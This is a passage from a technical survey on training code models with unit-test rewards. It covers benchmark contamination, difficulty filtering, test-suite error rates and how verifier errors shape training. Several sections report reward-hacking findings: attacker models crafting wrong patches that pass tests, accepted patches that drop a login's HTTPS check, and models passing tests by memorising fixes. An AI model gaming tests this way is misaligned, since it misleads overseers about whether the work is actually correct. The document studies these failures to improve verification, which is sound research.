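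A task can pass every mechanical check and still teach the policy little. *daVinci-Env* gives two examples. In one, the issue requires checking a full commit hash (a version's identifier), but the first seven characters are enough to pass the test. In the other, the issue names the file and the string to change, which leaves the policy almost nothing to work out.

### Duplicates, benchmark problems and licences

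Popular contest problems appear on several sites and in several datasets. Li, Fu and colleagues matched problems by web address, then by text with spaces and line breaks removed, and found 3,392 that APPS and CodeContests share. Exact matching misses reworded copies, so Xu and colleagues converted each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and removed questions whose embeddings were too similar. They compared questions only within each source, so questions modeled on APPS could still overlap with those modeled on TACO, which contains many APPS problems.

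Overlap with a benchmark is more serious, because a policy that has practiced on the test problems will score well without having improved in general. Trainers use three kinds of separation:

- By date: CodeContests uses problems published up to July 14, 2021 for training and later ones for evaluation. *CodeScaler* (2026) trains partly on LiveCodeBench problems from before August 2024 and keeps the following six months for testing. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes DeepCoder, a set of 24,000 problems from much the same sources.
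- By project: the repositories in SWE-Gym are all different from those in SWE-bench.
- By similarity: Xu and colleagues treat a question as contaminated if the similarity between its embedding and that of a benchmark question exceeds 0.95.

A July 2024 cutoff prevents contamination of an evaluation only if the model's earlier training on general text also stopped by then, which is unlikely for a model from 2026. A high similarity threshold may miss the same problem retold with a different story. The public GitHub solutions that Xia and colleagues used as references may also be in a model's general training data, so a rollout may pass partly because the model memorized a solution.

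Licences also limit the supply. Li, Fu and colleagues say they chose their websites partly because of legal restrictions. A contest problem may combine a statement from the organizers, solutions from contestants and tests from a third party, and permission to use one does not cover the others.

### Filtering by difficulty

Under a binary reward, all rollouts for a problem that the policy always or never solves get the same reward, so they contribute nothing to the update. These rollouts can use up much of the computation. For example, if a training set has 9,000 problems, of which the policy always solves a third and never solves another third, one pass with groups of sixteen takes 144,000 rollouts, and 96,000 of them contribute nothing.

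Trainers can remove such problems in advance if they know how often a model solves them. KodCode gives GPT-4o's pass rate on each problem and labels a problem easy if the rate is above two-thirds and hard if it is below one-third. But these rates are specific to GPT-4o, so a smaller model may never solve a problem labeled easy, and a stronger one may always solve a problem labeled hard.

Testing the policy itself is more relevant but requires enough attempts. Suppose that a trainer samples four programs per problem and drops the problem if they all pass or all fail:

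| Policy's true success rate | Chance that the filter drops the problem | Chance that a group of 16 has both passes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1% | 96% | 15% |
| 10% | 66% | 81% |
| 50% | 12.5% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 81% | 56% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

The filter would usually drop a problem with a 10% success rate, even though most groups of rollouts for it would provide a training signal. Success rates also change as the policy learns, so a filter applied only before training becomes less accurate. Dynamic sampling avoids this by filtering again at each step, but it has to generate the rollouts first.

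A success rate of zero is also ambiguous, because the problem may be hard or its tests may be broken. Running a trusted solution against the tests helps to distinguish the two. The mix in *CodeScaler* keeps only problems whose official solution passes every test. For repository tasks, running the tests before and after the fix serves the same purpose. If the solution passes, a trainer has more reason to keep a problem that the policy cannot yet solve.

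In experiments with less common programming languages, Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues found that an initial accuracy of 0.09% was enough for a policy to begin learning. Their main training set had 5,369 problems, and they sampled a group of 32 rollouts for each. At that accuracy, at most about 150 groups in a full pass would contain a correct program. A filter that dropped problems the policy failed to solve in four attempts would have removed almost the entire training set.

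## False positives and false negatives in test suites

When a policy rarely writes correct programs, even a small false positive rate can mean that most of the programs rewarded are wrong. In one of Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues' experiments, the policy started at an accuracy of 0.09%, which is about 1,110 wrong programs for every correct one. If the tests accepted just 1% of the wrong programs, about eleven wrong programs would earn the reward for every correct one.

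### A test suite as a classifier

*AetherCode* treats the tests for a problem as a binary classifier, a procedure that sorts programs into correct and wrong. Measuring its errors takes a collection of programs that someone has already labeled by other means. Two rates then describe the suite:

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{\text{correct programs accepted}}{\text{all correct programs}} \qquad \text{TNR} = \frac{\text{wrong programs rejected}}{\text{all wrong programs}}$$

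False negatives (correct programs that fail) lower the true positive rate (TPR), also called recall. False positives (wrong programs that pass) lower the true negative rate (TNR). The false positive rate (FPR) is 1 − TNR.

Precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct, and it depends on the policy as well as the tests. If the policy solves a problem with probability p,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

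The table shows how a suite with a TPR of 98% and a TNR of 90% classifies 1,000 programs. The last column gives the precision for a TNR of 99% instead.

| Correct programs in 1,000 | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Precision | Precision at 99% TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 882 | 10 | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 500 | 490 | 50 | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| 50 | 49 | 95 | 34.0% | 83.8% |
| 10 | 9.8 | 99 | 9.0% | 49.7% |
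| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% |

With the same tests, programs that pass are nearly always correct on an easy problem but usually incorrect on a hard one. Weak tests therefore do the most damage when few programs are correct. Removing the remaining false negatives would barely improve precision. If 50 of 1,000 programs are correct, raising the TPR from 98% to 100% raises precision only from 34.0% to 34.5%.

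The last row also means that problems the policy cannot solve can still produce a training signal. With an FPR of 10%, and assuming independent errors, 81% of groups of sixteen would contain at least one accepted program, and every positive advantage would go to an incorrect program.

A suite's TPR and TNR depend on the programs it tests. Suppose the tests for the largest-number problem include a list with a single number but no list of only negative numbers. They reject program C, which crashes on a single number, and accept program B, which starts from 0. The TNR is close to 100% if most of the policy's wrong programs resemble C, but it falls toward zero with the same tests if training removes the crashes and leaves programs like B.

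It is unclear how much stronger models reduce a test suite's ability to reject wrong code in practice. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite a verifier without reference answers whose true negative rate (the share of wrong answers it rejects) fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model writing the answers became stronger. They regard a similar decline in verifiers with references, such as test suites, as a hypothesis.

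### Wrong programs that pass

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* describes an early manual audit. For each dataset, the researchers took 50 problems for which a 1-billion-parameter model had produced a passing program, and read one passing program for each. One of the datasets was HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems.

| Dataset | Tests per problem | Programs sampled per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
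|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21 | 10,000 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 8 | 200 | 30% | not applicable |
| CodeContests, before adding tests | 12 | 1,000,000 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final version | 204 | 1,000,000 | 4% | 46% |

The paper calls the fourth column a false positive rate, but it is the share of accepted programs that were wrong, or one minus precision. That share depends on how many programs the model wrote. If a suite accepted one wrong program in 100,000, a million attempts at a problem the model can't solve would still produce about ten passes. With 200 attempts, the chance of even one pass would be 0.2%. The 62% therefore doesn't estimate what a trainer would see with sixteen rollouts per problem.

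The fall to 4% is large, but the estimate is based on only two wrong programs out of 50, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 14%. Part of the fall also comes from removing problems with too few tests. The new tests were much less effective at rejecting inefficient programs, since another 42% of the accepted programs were correct but too slow.

In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) measured the same weakness by adding tests. Their system, EvalPlus, prompts ChatGPT with a HumanEval reference solution to write about 30 inputs. It then alters the numbers, strings and lists in those inputs to generate up to 1,000 more, discards any that violate the problem's requirements, and runs the reference solution to get the expected outputs. This increased the average number of tests per problem about 80-fold, from 9.6 to 764.

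One of ChatGPT's programs passed the original tests despite a bug. It was supposed to return the sorted common elements of two lists, but it sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which does not preserve order. It failed when both lists were [6, 8, 1].

GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% because about 20 of its 145 accepted programs failed the new tests. Across 26 models, pass@1 fell by up to 19.3% in relative terms and pass@100 by up to 28.9%. Some rankings also changed. WizardCoder-CodeLlama, an open model, tied with ChatGPT on the original tests but led it by only about two problems on the new ones.

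The extra tests were mostly redundant. Liu and colleagues selected small subsets by different criteria and compared GPT-4's scores, always leaving out GPT-4's own programs when choosing the tests:

| Tests | Average per problem | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Subset with the same branch coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Subset that kills the same mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% |
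| Subset that rejects the same wrong programs from other models | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| Full EvalPlus suite | 764 | 76.2% |

Fourteen tests per problem, selected because they had exposed real mistakes by other models, caught most of the errors that 764 tests caught. Tests selected for code coverage caught few of the errors, and selecting tests that detect artificial mutants worked less well than selecting tests that detect actual wrong programs.

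Adding tests can also create false negatives if the reference solution is wrong. Liu and colleagues found faults in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. One solution, meant to check dates, rejected December 31, 1999 because it was missing a pair of brackets. None of the original tests used such a date, so the fault did not affect their results. If EvalPlus had used the old solution to compute the expected output for that date, it would have failed every program that correctly accepted the date. The researchers rewrote all the reference solutions to prevent this.

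Even a careful expansion of a test suite can overstate how many wrong programs the original tests accept. In a study of MBPP that Gupta and Joshi summarize, inspection showed that only about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed an extended set were wrong.

According to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original fix changed, so a patch can break a feature covered by another file and still pass. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified, which found that an average of 7.8% of the patches that passed were wrong. It also cites a manual analysis of 251 patches from an agent using GPT-4, which found that 12.75% were wrong but passed.

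### Looking for wrong patches on purpose

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked how many tasks would accept a deliberately wrong patch. Rajan gave a language model the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the original fix, and had it propose up to three patches meant to pass without solving the problem. For each patch that passed, another model wrote a script to compare the patch's behavior with that of the original fix on 6 to 12 inputs.

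| Attacker | Tasks that accept a patch with different behavior | Tasks where it differs on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing the original fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The first version of the study reported 28.6% (14 of 49 tasks), which Gupta and Joshi give as 28.5%. On three of those 14 tasks, the attacker's only passing patches were the real fix, so Rajan corrected the count to 11 tasks, or 22.4%, after adding the comparison. The third column is the safer measure of error, because a patch that differs from the original fix may be a valid alternative.

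The sample further limits what can be concluded from these figures. Rajan took the first 50 tasks in the dataset's order and dropped one whose original fix failed in the test setup. The tasks all come from astropy and Django, two of the benchmark's twelve projects. The percentages also measure whether an attacker can find a wrong patch that passes, not how often an ordinary policy submits one.

Rajan also has evidence on that from agent runs that SWE-smith's developers used to train a model, all with patches that had passed the tests. Among 873 of these patches, one per task and none identical to the original fix, 169 (19.4%) gave a different result on a case that the issue described. A language model reviewed the 169 and judged 60 of them wrong, or 6.9% of the 873. One patch dropped the HTTPS check from a login service, and another loaded only 400 of the 589 components it was supposed to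 load. Most of the rest differed harmlessly, for example in formatting. A second model's review put the range at 6.4% to 10.5%, but no human labeled any cases. In a newer dataset, Open-SWE-Traces, the share was 2.3%.

The measured share of wrong patches can depend heavily on what counts as wrong. *TestJack* (2026) describes an audit that writes new tests for each passing patch and keeps only the tests that the original fix passes. According to Rajan, this audit refuted 43.5% of passing runs on the DeepSWE benchmark. Rajan's own audit covered 1,344 passing patches from different runs on DeepSWE and found that 542 (40%) differed from the reference on a stated requirement. After further review by language models, only 12 (0.9%) were confirmed as errors, which Rajan calls a lower bound. The two audits detected differences at about the same rate, so most of the gap between 43.5% and 0.9% probably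 comes from how they decided which differences were errors.

### Correct programs that fail

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every flaw they found. They judged 59.4% of the tasks, or 82, to have serious flaws in the tests or description:

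- 49 had narrow tests, which insist on details of one implementation. In a task from the Python tool pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions.
- 26 had wide tests, which check for features outside the description. One task from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single missing root, but the original change fixed three separate issues and its tests cover all of them.
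- 7 had other flaws.

These 138 were the tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. A model can fail because the tests reject correct fixes, so this selection favors tasks with false negatives, and the 59.4% does not represent the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the overall share would be 16.4%, somewhat below Aggarwal and Hu's 23%.

The figure also counts tasks, not programs. A narrow test might reject one correct patch in ten or nearly all of them, so the TPR can't be estimated from the audit. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, came closer to an estimate in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It asked maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects to review 31 patches that had failed the tests. The patches covered 27 issues, and the maintainers found a valid patch for only one of them.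 With so few issues, the true share of issues with a valid patch could be as high as 19%, so this result does not contradict OpenAI's audit.

A model can pass a narrow test if it remembers the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that was not in the task description. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A sound fix written without that knowledge would have failed the tests.

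OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with larger tasks, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had examined the descriptions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. In a closer review of those 286, a researcher working with AI agents judged 200 broken (27% of the public tasks), and a panel of engineers judged 249 broken (34%). OpenAI therefore estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

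The unflagged tasks were not reviewed this way, so the count may miss some flaws. Not all the broken tasks are false negatives, because some have tests that check too little. This was the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent review.

Errors in official tests can spread to other measurements. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) scores test suites on whether they accept correct patches and reject wrong ones, using 82,579 patches for 619 tasks. It labels a patch correct if the official tests accept it, including for the 342 tasks that come from SWE-bench Pro. A suite would therefore lose points for accepting a valid patch that a faulty official test had rejected.

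*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a repair of the benchmark that took 23 engineers 404 hours, fixed 391 tasks and removed 89. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks, all but about four. Unless the model had memorized the fixes, few of the tests can still require details that a strong model cannot infer. False positives have proved harder to remove. In a sample of 100 repaired tasks, Rajan's attacker found wrong patches that passed the tests on 23.

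Stricter tests that catch more wrong solutions often reject more correct ones too. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block the wrong patches, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result failed on the original fix. Running each new test on a trusted solution catches this mistake, but the test may still reject other correct solutions.

### What a perfect score on known programs means

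*AetherCode* reports a true positive rate and a true negative rate of 100% for its 456 problems. It collected more than 30,000 human solutions, at least 5 correct and 20 wrong for each problem, and generated an initial set of tests automatically. A person checked the code that validates inputs, so that no test would break the rules of its problem. The automatic tests did not catch every wrong solution, so 67 recruited competitive programmers studied the solutions and wrote tests to make the wrong ones fail.

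The programmers were working toward a 100% TNR, so reaching it is not an independent check of the result. A fair estimate would need wrong programs that the test writers had never seen.

Even if a suite rejected all of 20 unseen incorrect programs, its FPR could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. On a problem that the policy solves 1% of the time, an FPR of 1% is enough to make about half the accepted programs wrong. Language models may also make mistakes that none of the human contestants made. The developers recognized that a small collection of wrong solutions was weak evidence, particularly one with fewer than 50, and had a team of contest medalists audit the tests for every problem. The audit makes gaps less likely, but no one has measured how many remain.

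### Passing code and mergeable code

Even a test suite that made no errors would check only what a program does. A six-line program for the largest-number problem and a 200-line one full of copied code could pass the same tests, though no maintainer would want the second.

For a METR study, four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that AI agents had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Most of these patches had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they didn't know which patches were human. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided the AI acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for variation in reviewers' judgment. After this adjustment, METR estimated that the maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

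Some of those patches were ordinary false positives, which failed to fix the issue or broke other code. Others worked but were too verbose or ignored the project's conventions. METR found that GPT-5 did noticeably worse on code quality than the Anthropic models in the study.

The comparison was harsh on the agents because they had a single attempt and could not respond to comments as a human contributor would, though it was also lenient in that maintainers were told to overlook missing tests. The newest model tested dates from September 2025, and later ones may do better. METR also thinks that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. A binary reward from tests does not encourage better quality, because the clean patch and the messy one both score 1 and receive the same advantage.

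## What wrong verdicts do to training

A test suite can accept more wrong programs than correct ones and still improve the policy. Suppose the suite accepts 95% of correct programs and 25% of wrong ones, and the policy solves a problem in one of every five attempts. Slightly more than half of the accepted programs are then wrong. But a correct program is nearly four times as likely as a wrong one to receive the reward, and the policy learns from this difference.

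### How errors weaken the learning signal

Assume that the verifier's errors depend only on whether a program is correct. With a binary reward, a correct program then earns TPR on average and a wrong one earns FPR. The difference is

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

which statisticians call Youden's index. Perfect tests have a J of 1, and a coin toss has a J of 0. In the example, J is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70.

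If a share p of the programs is correct, the average reward is FPR + pJ, where FPR is the tests' false positive rate and J is their true positive rate minus FPR. Subtracting this average gives correct programs an expected advantage of J(1 − p) and wrong ones −Jp. Perfect tests would give 1 − p and −p, so the errors multiply both by J. For p = 0.2 and J = 0.7, a correct program gets +0.56 on average instead of +0.80, and a wrong one gets −0.14 instead of −0.20. The expected update points in the same direction but is 30% smaller.

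This result holds for advantages that are only centred, meaning that the trainer subtracts the group's mean and does nothing else. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, which the errors change too. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that in a large group the average gap between the advantages of correct and wrong programs becomes J/σ. In groups of sixteen, counting silent groups as zero, the example works out as follows:

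| Policy's success rate | Gap with perfect tests | Gap with TPR 0.95 and FPR 0.25 | Share of the signal left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.73 | 1.53 | 41% |
| 20% | 2.35 | 1.39 | 59% |
| 50% | 1.93 | 1.38 | 71% |
| 95% | 3.27 | 2.07 | 63% |

Centring alone would leave 70% in every row. The loss is greatest on the hardest problem, where perfect tests would give a single correct program a very large advantage. With an FPR of 25%, about four wrong programs in each group of sixteen also pass, so they get the same advantage as the correct one, and that advantage is smaller.

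Clipping complicates the calculation further. Rad and colleagues find that it makes no difference to a first approximation if the updates are small. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) work out the exact effect in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. A wrong push of −A cancels a right push of +A as long as the probability ratio stays within the clipping range. Outside the range they do not cancel, and the remainder pulls the ratio back. They also point out that Adam, the optimizer they used, adjusts its steps to the recent size of the gradients, so a 30% weaker signal need not produce 30% smaller steps.

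### Slower learning or a different outcome

Rad and colleagues asked whether errors only slow training down or change where it ends. Their model follows the probability b that the policy writes a wrong program for a given problem. In its simplest form, with one kind of correct program and one kind of wrong program, b changes at the rate

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, wrong programs gradually disappear, however weak the signal. At zero the policy drifts without improving, and below zero the wrong programs take over. The model therefore predicts that errors affect the rate of learning but not its "fate", as long as J stays positive.

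To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems with groups of eight. They treated the unit-test verdict as the truth and flipped it at random with chosen probabilities. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps each. The table gives the average pass@1 on 594 other problems, where the untrained model scored about 12.8%.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Pass@1 after training | Change in points |
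|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The effects go in the predicted directions. The claim about the final outcome remains untested because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues say they take no position on where the curves would end. Their analysis also limits the claim to training without a drift penalty. With a penalty, the policy settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance, and a smaller J moves that point toward more wrong programs.

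The two runs at J = 0.3 suggest that false positives harm training more than false negatives do, but the difference is 1.4 points, or about eight problems, and comes from a single value of J. Rad and colleagues connect it to their result on the last stage of training, where the share of wrong programs falls in proportion to 1/t² without false negatives and 1/t with them. However, 1/t² is the faster decline, so by that result the run with false positives should have done better, not worse.

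The standard deviation is a better explanation. At a success rate of 12.8%, a 70% false positive rate means that many wrong programs in each group pass. The average gap in advantage between correct and wrong programs is then 0.60 in groups of eight, compared with 0.75 when the errors are all false negatives. At success rates above 50%, false negatives shrink the gap more. If this is the cause, false positives do more harm on problems the policy usually fails, and false negatives on those it usually solves. An average over problems of very different difficulty cannot confirm this explanation.

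### Whole groups and single rollouts

Plesner and colleagues studied which verdicts go wrong together. They trained Qwen3 8B on the 374 training problems of MBPP, using groups of sixteen answers. The reward was the fraction of tests passed, or −0.25 for an answer with no code block. In the main experiment, they flipped every test result for a whole group with a fixed probability, making a new random draw each time the problem came up.

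Moderate amounts of this noise did little harm to the policy. Averaged over two late evaluations, the model trained on clean rewards scored 0.890 on 90 validation problems, up from 0.487 before training. Flip rates from 5% to 20% lowered that score by less than 1 percentage point. The drop was 1.4 points at 25%, 2.0 at 30% and 8.4 at 40%. At 50%, where J is zero, the score fell to 0.355 and varied greatly between runs.

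The confidence intervals are wide, however. At a 20% flip rate, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and at a 5% flip rate, from a loss of 4.3 to a gain of 2.7. These intervals reflect only differences between training runs on the same 90 problems, so they leave out uncertainty about other problems. Plesner and colleagues say they have not established a safe error rate.

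A 20% flip rate gives a J of 0.6, lower than the 0.7 at which Rad and colleagues' model lost more than a quarter of its improvement. Training length may explain much of the difference between the two results. Rad and colleagues trained on each problem twice, whereas Plesner and colleagues trained on each about 33 times, with fresh errors each time, so the errors had many more chances to average out.

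The structure of the noise also mattered. The next table shows the best validation reward at a 10% flip rate for Qwen3 8B and for GLM4 9B, another open model.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for the group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results for one rollout | 0.864 | 0.866 |
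| Each result separately | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Flips within single rollouts did more damage than flips shared by the group, but most noisy settings had only one or two runs.

The advantage formula helps to explain this. Flipping a whole group turns each reward r into 1 − r, which reverses the sign of every advantage and leaves its size alone. At a 10% flip rate, nine visits to a problem push the policy the right way for every one that pushes it the wrong way, so on average 80% of the signal survives. Silent groups stay silent, since sixteen failures become sixteen passes. (The format penalty is an exception, because it does not flip.)

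Flipping the verdict on a single rollout changes which programs are reinforced. In a group of sixteen programs with one correct, the correct program normally gets an advantage of 3.87. If one wrong program flips to a pass, both get 2.65. If the correct program flips to a failure, all sixteen rewards are equal and the group provides no training signal. With a 10% chance of a flip for each rollout, 81% of groups have at least one error. Groups whose programs are all correct or all wrong should also provide no signal, but 81% of them now push the policy in random directions. These pushes cancel on average but make each update noisier. Plesner and colleagues caution that the algebra gives a reason to study the structure of errors and does not prove which kind generalizes best.

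Whole-group noise is also an unusually mild model of a faulty verifier, because a missing test consistently affects some programs in a group but not others.

Gupta and Joshi collect results on mathematics that show how much tolerance for wrong rewards varies. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a standard benchmark when the trainers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, even though J was still 0.4. In another study, which used a fixed training budget and a drift penalty, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. A positive J therefore does not guarantee that a real training run will succeed.

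### Replacing execution with a model's judgment

Plesner and colleagues also replaced execution of the unit tests with a judge, a language model that read the program and predicted whether each test would pass. The policy's best validation reward was 0.900 with real execution, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the policy peaked early, at step 39, and then got worse on the real tests while the judge's scores continued to rise.

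Both judges accepted more than 90% of the true passes. The smaller one had lower precision, which makes false positives a plausible cause of the difference, but precision also falls when the policy writes fewer correct programs. Each judge was used in only one run and graded only the policy it was training. The comparison therefore shows that the choice of judge can matter a great deal, but not which property of the judge is responsible.

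Gupta and Joshi cite this study as advice to put precision first, but its current version does not support that. A further experiment varied the two error rates separately, but it applied each kind of error to the whole group at once. If only one kind occurred, every program in the group got the same verdict, so the group gave no training signal. Swapping the two rates left the distribution of advantages unchanged, so the experiment could not show which kind of error is worse.

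### When the same error recurs

Following an earlier study, Gupta and Joshi call an error random if the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the program is correct, and systematic if it depends on some other property of the answer. Weak tests make systematic errors. In the largest-number problem, for example, a suite with no all-negative list accepts program B every time.

Suppose that a policy's programs fall into three types:

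- 25% are correct, like program A.
- 37.5% start from 0, like program B.
- 37.5% crash on a list with a single number, like program C.

The suite accepts every A and every B and rejects every C. Its TPR is 1, its FPR is 0.5 and its J is 0.5, so the simple model predicts that accuracy will rise to 100%.

In a group of sixteen with these shares, ten programs pass. Each A and each B gets an advantage of +0.77, and each C gets −1.29. Training removes the C programs, but A and B programs always get the same reward. If A and B keep their relative shares, accuracy rises to 40% and stops there. By then every wrong program is a B, so the FPR has risen to 1 and J has fallen to 0. All programs in a group now get the same reward, so their advantages are zero and training has no signal to learn from.

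The outcome could be worse, with accuracy falling to zero. In the fuller version of Rad and colleagues' model, which allows several kinds of correct program, the kind that starts with the largest share eventually displaces the others. The update depends only on rewards, so the same mathematics applies to wrong programs that are accepted. B starts with a larger share than A, so it would displace A.

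If the errors were random, with every wrong program passing half the time, B would earn an average reward of 0.5 and A would earn 1, so training would make A more likely relative to B. The two verifiers start with the same TPR, FPR and J, but the policy learns to solve the problem only with the one whose errors are random. So a policy's ability to learn despite random noise is poor evidence that it will learn despite weak tests.

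Experiments with systematic errors had similar results. In a mathematics study that Gupta and Joshi summarize, researchers replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Replacing 10% of them lowered the average score on five benchmarks by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8. The damage can be much larger if the policy learns to trigger the error. In an arithmetic experiment, a checker that wrongly rewarded the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%.

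### An experiment with naturally weak tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how the existing weaknesses of a public test suite affect training. One set of runs used MBPP's original tests, about three per problem, as the reward. The other used the extra tests that the EvalPlus project generated for the same problems, about 105 each. The two sets were otherwise identical, each with five runs of 400 steps on 250 problems, using Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct and groups of eight. Zhang fixed the main comparison and its margin before running the experiment.

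The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training than the extra tests did. On 292 held-out problems, where both groups of policies were scored with extra tests, those trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower. The 90% interval for this difference runs from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower, well inside the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set.

The margin is wide for this experiment, though, because both sets of policies improved by only about 2 points on the held-out problems. A loss of 0.74 points is consistent with the data and would be about a third of that gain. With so little learning in either case, there was little gain for weak tests to reduce.

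The false positives were concentrated in the 77 training problems where a check before training had already found some. On those problems, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. The check needed only 16 programs per problem, which Zhang sampled from the untrained model to count how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Its results had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives among the programs rewarded in training. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst suites would remove about half of the false positives.

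In this MBPP study, only about half of the false positives were wrong programs. The rest had other causes, such as faulty extra tests, inputs that broke the problem's rules, and time limits.

In 11.9% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every accepted program was a false positive, so all the positive advantage went to wrong programs. Yet false positives' share of the rewarded programs barely changed during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last. According to Zhang, the policy already wrote these programs before training, and training on the weak tests failed to correct them but did not introduce new ones. On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs differed, so the policy had not converged on one mistake.

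Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models and found that false positives were distributed similarly. Neither model showed growth over 800 steps either, although for one of them the test could easily have missed a moderate increase. On held-out problems with weak original tests, the first model did 1.6 points better when trained on the extra tests, but the second did 1.4 points worse.

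These results are consistent with the example of programs A and B, which implies that wrong programs of an accepted type will survive training on the problems where the tests miss them. They did survive. The example doesn't address whether the policy will make the same mistake on other problems. Zhang found little sign of the mistake spreading this way in models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

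### Correcting for known error rates

If a trainer knows the error rates, some of the damage from random errors is reversible. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two methods. The backward correction replaces the reward r with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

With a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.25, the corrected reward is 1.07 for a pass and −0.36 for a failure. A correct program then earns exactly 1 on average and a wrong one exactly 0, as with perfect tests. However, updates are noisier because dividing by a small J magnifies every remaining error.

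GRPO would cancel this correction if the trainer applied it to the rewards. It computes advantages by subtracting the mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation, which removes any shift or rescaling. Cai and colleagues therefore skip this normalization and pass the corrected values directly to the policy update.

Cai and colleagues' forward correction needs only the false negative rate (FNR). It weights each accepted program by FNR and each rejected one by FNR − 1, which gives +0.05 and −0.95 in the example. The weights average zero for correct programs and −0.70, or −J, for wrong ones, so the policy improves by moving away from wrong programs. To estimate the FNR during training, they have a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers.

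Gupta and Joshi report large gains from the forward correction when they injected the errors themselves: the score was 31.2 with it and 20.4 without it. With real verifiers' errors, the gains over a rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points. These experiments were mainly on mathematics, where the typical error is to reject a correct answer in an unexpected format. When the reference answers were the model's own mistakes, the forward correction failed even with the true error rates.

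Weak unit tests cause the same problem. Both corrections start from the verdict. Programs A and B have the same verdict, so any formula based on it alone gives them the same weight. To tell them apart, the trainer needs an input on which they behave differently, such as a list of only negative numbers.

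## Generating test inputs with language models

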